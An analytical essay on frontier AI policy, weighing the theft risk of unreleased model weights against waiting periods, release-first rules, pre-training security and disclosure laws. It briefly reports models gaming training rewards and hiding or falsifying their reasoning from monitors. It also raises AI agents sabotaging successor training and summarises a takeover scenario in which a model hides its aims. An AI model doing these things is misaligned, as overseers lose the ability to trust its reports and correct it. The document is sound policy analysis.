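*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that by November 2026, many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Models were getting better at cheating to earn rewards in training, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal for good or to stop training new ones.

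The report is good evidence that the debate is happening, but not of how many employees are on each side. "Many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the research staff, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist. Some insiders also thought the problems were fixable. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", referring to how the company trains and uses its models. Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe from theft either. At the illustrative rate of 1% a month, a model that stays internal for a year has an 11% chance of being stolen, although public models might have caught up with it by then.

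### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay Dario Amodei published on 30 November 2026, outlines possible laws for frontier AI. Amodei suggests a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a government agency could lengthen. During this period, a much more capable model "cannot be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

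The waiting period would restrict only research that makes future models more capable, so a developer could still release the model to the public on the first day. In a separate proposal, Amodei would let the government block a release that posed an unacceptable risk, but a model that passed could go on sale during the waiting period. GPT-5.5 probably went from pretraining to release in less than 60 days, and the rule would not necessarily have delayed its launch. A developer could also give outside testers their 20 business days within the same period.

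The rule might even shorten some exposure windows. A developer could not use its new model to build the next one for two or three months, so it would lose much of the kind of advantage that Astra gave OpenAI before launch and would have less reason to delay selling the model. Fewer researchers and AI agents would also need access to the model in its first weeks, which might make it slightly harder to steal.

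The best argument for the waiting period is that it gives people time to find a model's flaws before it influences its successors. Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successors without humans, and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow this.

The strongest objection is that the wait would not slow progress very much. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the idea in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a mathematical model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers kept using the best AI model that had completed its wait, which was only slightly weaker. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that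 a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. His estimate agrees with Gould and Bostock's, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the same group's modelling. Lifland still likes the idea and wants a longer wait.

The rule would bind only the developer, so a foreign company that stole the weights on the first day could use the model for its own research immediately, while the developer had to wait until day 60 or 90. A longer waiting period would therefore make strong security more important, even if it did not change the release date.

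Anthropic is trying a 14-day version for each model that advances the frontier. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) noted that this is much shorter than Amodei recommended and presented it as a sign of the commercial pressure on AI companies. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen it.

A rule like this also has to define when the wait begins, since a developer saves many snapshots during training. In the forum post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), annawang proposes that developers file a hash of each snapshot with an auditor. A hash is a short code calculated from the weights that identifies them but can't be used to reconstruct them. For a fixed number of days after the filing, staff could use the snapshot only for safety testing. The wait would be 10 days at first and might later rise to 90. Annawang would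 let developers keep training the model during the wait, partly because blocking training would give them a reason to save fewer snapshots for testing.

### Releasing a model before using it for research

Patel supports Amodei's waiting period but wants the public to have access to the model during that period. Under Patel's proposal, no company could use a model to build its successor until the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days.

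Patel's main argument is that if a company does not trust a model enough to let the public use it, it should not trust it to build a more powerful one. Patel thinks that before a company lets a model do AI research, it must solve every problem it would have to solve before a public release. If its monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, they are unlikely to catch a group of AI agents sabotaging the training of the next model.

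This is convincing for models that might act against their developer's wishes, but less so for models that criminals would misuse. A company could reasonably trust its own staff to use a skilled hacking model like Mythos Preview in a monitored data centre, but still worry about what millions of strangers would do with it. So the strongest objection to the proposal is that it would punish a company for taking longer to build safeguards against misuse, because every extra day before release would also delay its research by a day.

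Patel says companies should take the time to build classifiers, monitors and other safeguards, so the proposal sets no maximum for the exposure window. But it would heavily penalize a long one, as Mythos Preview shows. The next table assumes that each waiting period based on the end of training began on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's staff got an early version. It counts Fable 5 as the public version, as Patel does when using the two models as an example.

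| Rule | Earliest research use | Days after 24 February |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day trial | 10 March | 14 |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | 25 April to 25 May | 60 to 90 |
| Research only with publicly released models | 9 June | 105 |
| Patel's 90 days of public use | 7 September | 195 |

If the 19 days when Anthropic had to shut off Fable 5 did not count, the last date would be 26 September. Under Patel's rule, Anthropic would probably have tried to launch Fable 5 much sooner. It might have started work on the classifiers earlier, which would have been good, but it might instead have accepted weaker ones.

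The third row is Brinton's proposal. Brinton argues that secrecy about internal models worsens the race between developers, and that the proposed rule would do little harm to companies' revenue. Brinton does not expect the rule to slow AI progress enough by itself.

Patel's essay opens by listing four benefits of the 90-day rule: companies could learn from public use how to align their models, the public and governments would notice what AI can do, one company would be less likely to gain too much power, and the race would be less intense. The list does not include reducing theft, although thieves would have less time to steal a model before its release. Patel also suggests that public models might refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use them for it while American companies waited. A thief could still train the refusals out of a stolen copy.

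*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post by a member of the AI Futures Project, reaches a similar conclusion by considering how an AI might take over. In its scenario, a company uses a model internally to develop a more capable one, and the first model's goals shape those of the second. By the time anyone tests the second model for public release, it may be able to hide its aims or influence the release decision. The post recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and its own use of the model. In a footnote, it favours releasing models that are close to automating AI research before using them for that research.

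The post accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, and suggests that the biggest disadvantage of releasing early might be that rivals could use the model in their research or distil it. But it tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. That seems hard to defend, because attackers could then have started looking for software flaws at the same time as defenders such as Mozilla. The author thought the model posed little risk of a global catastrophe, but a large wave of cyberattacks could still do a lot of harm.

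The post mentions only briefly that somebody might steal an unreleased model's weights and make them public. It gives this as one of several reasons why a company could not count on keeping a dangerous model from the public forever. It does not argue that longer testing raises the chance of theft.

### Acting before the weights exist

In its January 2025 essay, METR gives theft a larger role, listing it as one of three ways a model can endanger the public before release, alongside misuse by staff and models that pursue unintended goals. It compares AI developers with laboratories that study dangerous pathogens and companies that work on nuclear technology, which have to take strong security measures long before anyone uses their products. METR writes that even storing a powerful model's weights could pose an "unacceptable security threat".

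METR proposes that developers forecast what a model will be able to do before they train it, avoid training models that their safeguards can't handle, and secure their existing weights before developing more powerful models. METR does not say that testing before release makes theft more likely.

The best argument for this approach is that creating the weights is hard to undo, unlike releasing the model. The strongest objection is that forecasts may be wrong. OpenAI, for example, learned how well Astra could hack only by testing a working model. A developer that waited until it was sure a model would be safe might never train it, while one that trusted an optimistic forecast could end up with a model it was not ready to protect. Testing snapshots during training helps, but those snapshots can also be stolen.

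Anthropic's latest delay is close to what METR recommended. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. The main reasons were to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. Reuters reported that Anthropic had moved pretraining from November to January and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then.

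The six-week delay applies to the pretraining of a model that does not exist yet. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a separate pause, on the general release of new advanced models. That pause is meant to improve misuse classifiers, and in the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei does not say how long it will last.

Pausing the release of a finished model leaves its weights exposed to theft for longer. At the illustrative rate of 1% a month, adding six weeks to a two-month wait raises the chance of theft before release by about 1.3 percentage points. Postponing pretraining by six weeks does not add to this risk, because there are no weights to steal yet. It also makes the break-even condition for longer waits easier to meet, because the security improvements could be in place before training begins. The company's current models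 stay on its servers in the meantime, and the same improvements might protect them too.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. It had also tightened internal security to make its models harder to steal. Anthropic's share price rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One day's trading proves little, but investors did not seem to punish the company for waiting.

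Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind or ahead. Lifland's modelling suggests the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The pretraining delay is therefore much less useful than a waiting period for slowing AI down. It does protect against theft better than an equally long delay at the end, provided that Anthropic spends the time on security.

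Amodei discusses theft as a reason to improve security before training, not as a reason to shorten testing. The essay's proposed laws would also require developers to assess security risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally.

### What developers have to disclose

Current laws were not designed to reveal how long a developer holds a model before release. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also assess and reduce the model's risks and protect it against cyberattack. Regulators could measure the wait from the notification, which may come before training ends, but it goes to the Commission rather than the public. The Code of Practice explains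 how developers can meet these duties.

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a report before they release such a model. The report must include their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside testers. New York's RAISE Act will impose the same requirements from the start of 2027. The public gets the report only when the exposure window is about to close. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Officials could learn from these summaries that a powerful unreleased model exists.

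None of these laws seems to require a developer to publish the date it finished training a model, so the public would still know when the exposure window closed but not when it opened.

In an April 2026 paper, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues pointed out that internal models keep changing. A rule about dates would therefore have to specify which snapshot counts, or companies could choose the one that made their wait look best. Another paper from that month, by Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, recommends a confidential annex, which would help regulators judge how exposed a model was but would not be visible to the public.

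The proposed waiting periods would create better records, because a regulator can't enforce a 60-day wait without knowing when it began. Under annawang's scheme, an auditor would hold a dated hash of every snapshot that the developer wanted to use internally. The time between the first hash and the release would give a minimum length for the exposure window, though the auditor might not publish it. Amodei would require public disclosure of serious incidents, which might reveal a theft but not how long a model waited if nothing went wrong. The period in Patel's rule would start at release, which is a public date, but it would be hard to check that the company had not used the model for research beforehand.

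Publishing the length of each wait could help attackers a little. METR acknowledges that transparency sometimes conflicts with security, so it asks developers to disclose their policies and any dangerous capabilities rather than everything about a model. If a company always held models for ten weeks, thieves could estimate when the next one would be ready. But they can already make a rough guess from the dates of past releases, and companies often give better clues. For example, Amodei has said publicly that Anthropic will not start pretraining its next model before January.

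The timing of the disclosure matters more. If a company announced that a finished model was on its servers and described what it could do, thieves would learn that there was something worth stealing now. Dates published on release day would reveal little about where the weights are or who can reach them, and it would be too late to steal that model before release. Models that are never released would need a separate deadline, such as a year after training ends, or the public record would leave out the longest waits.
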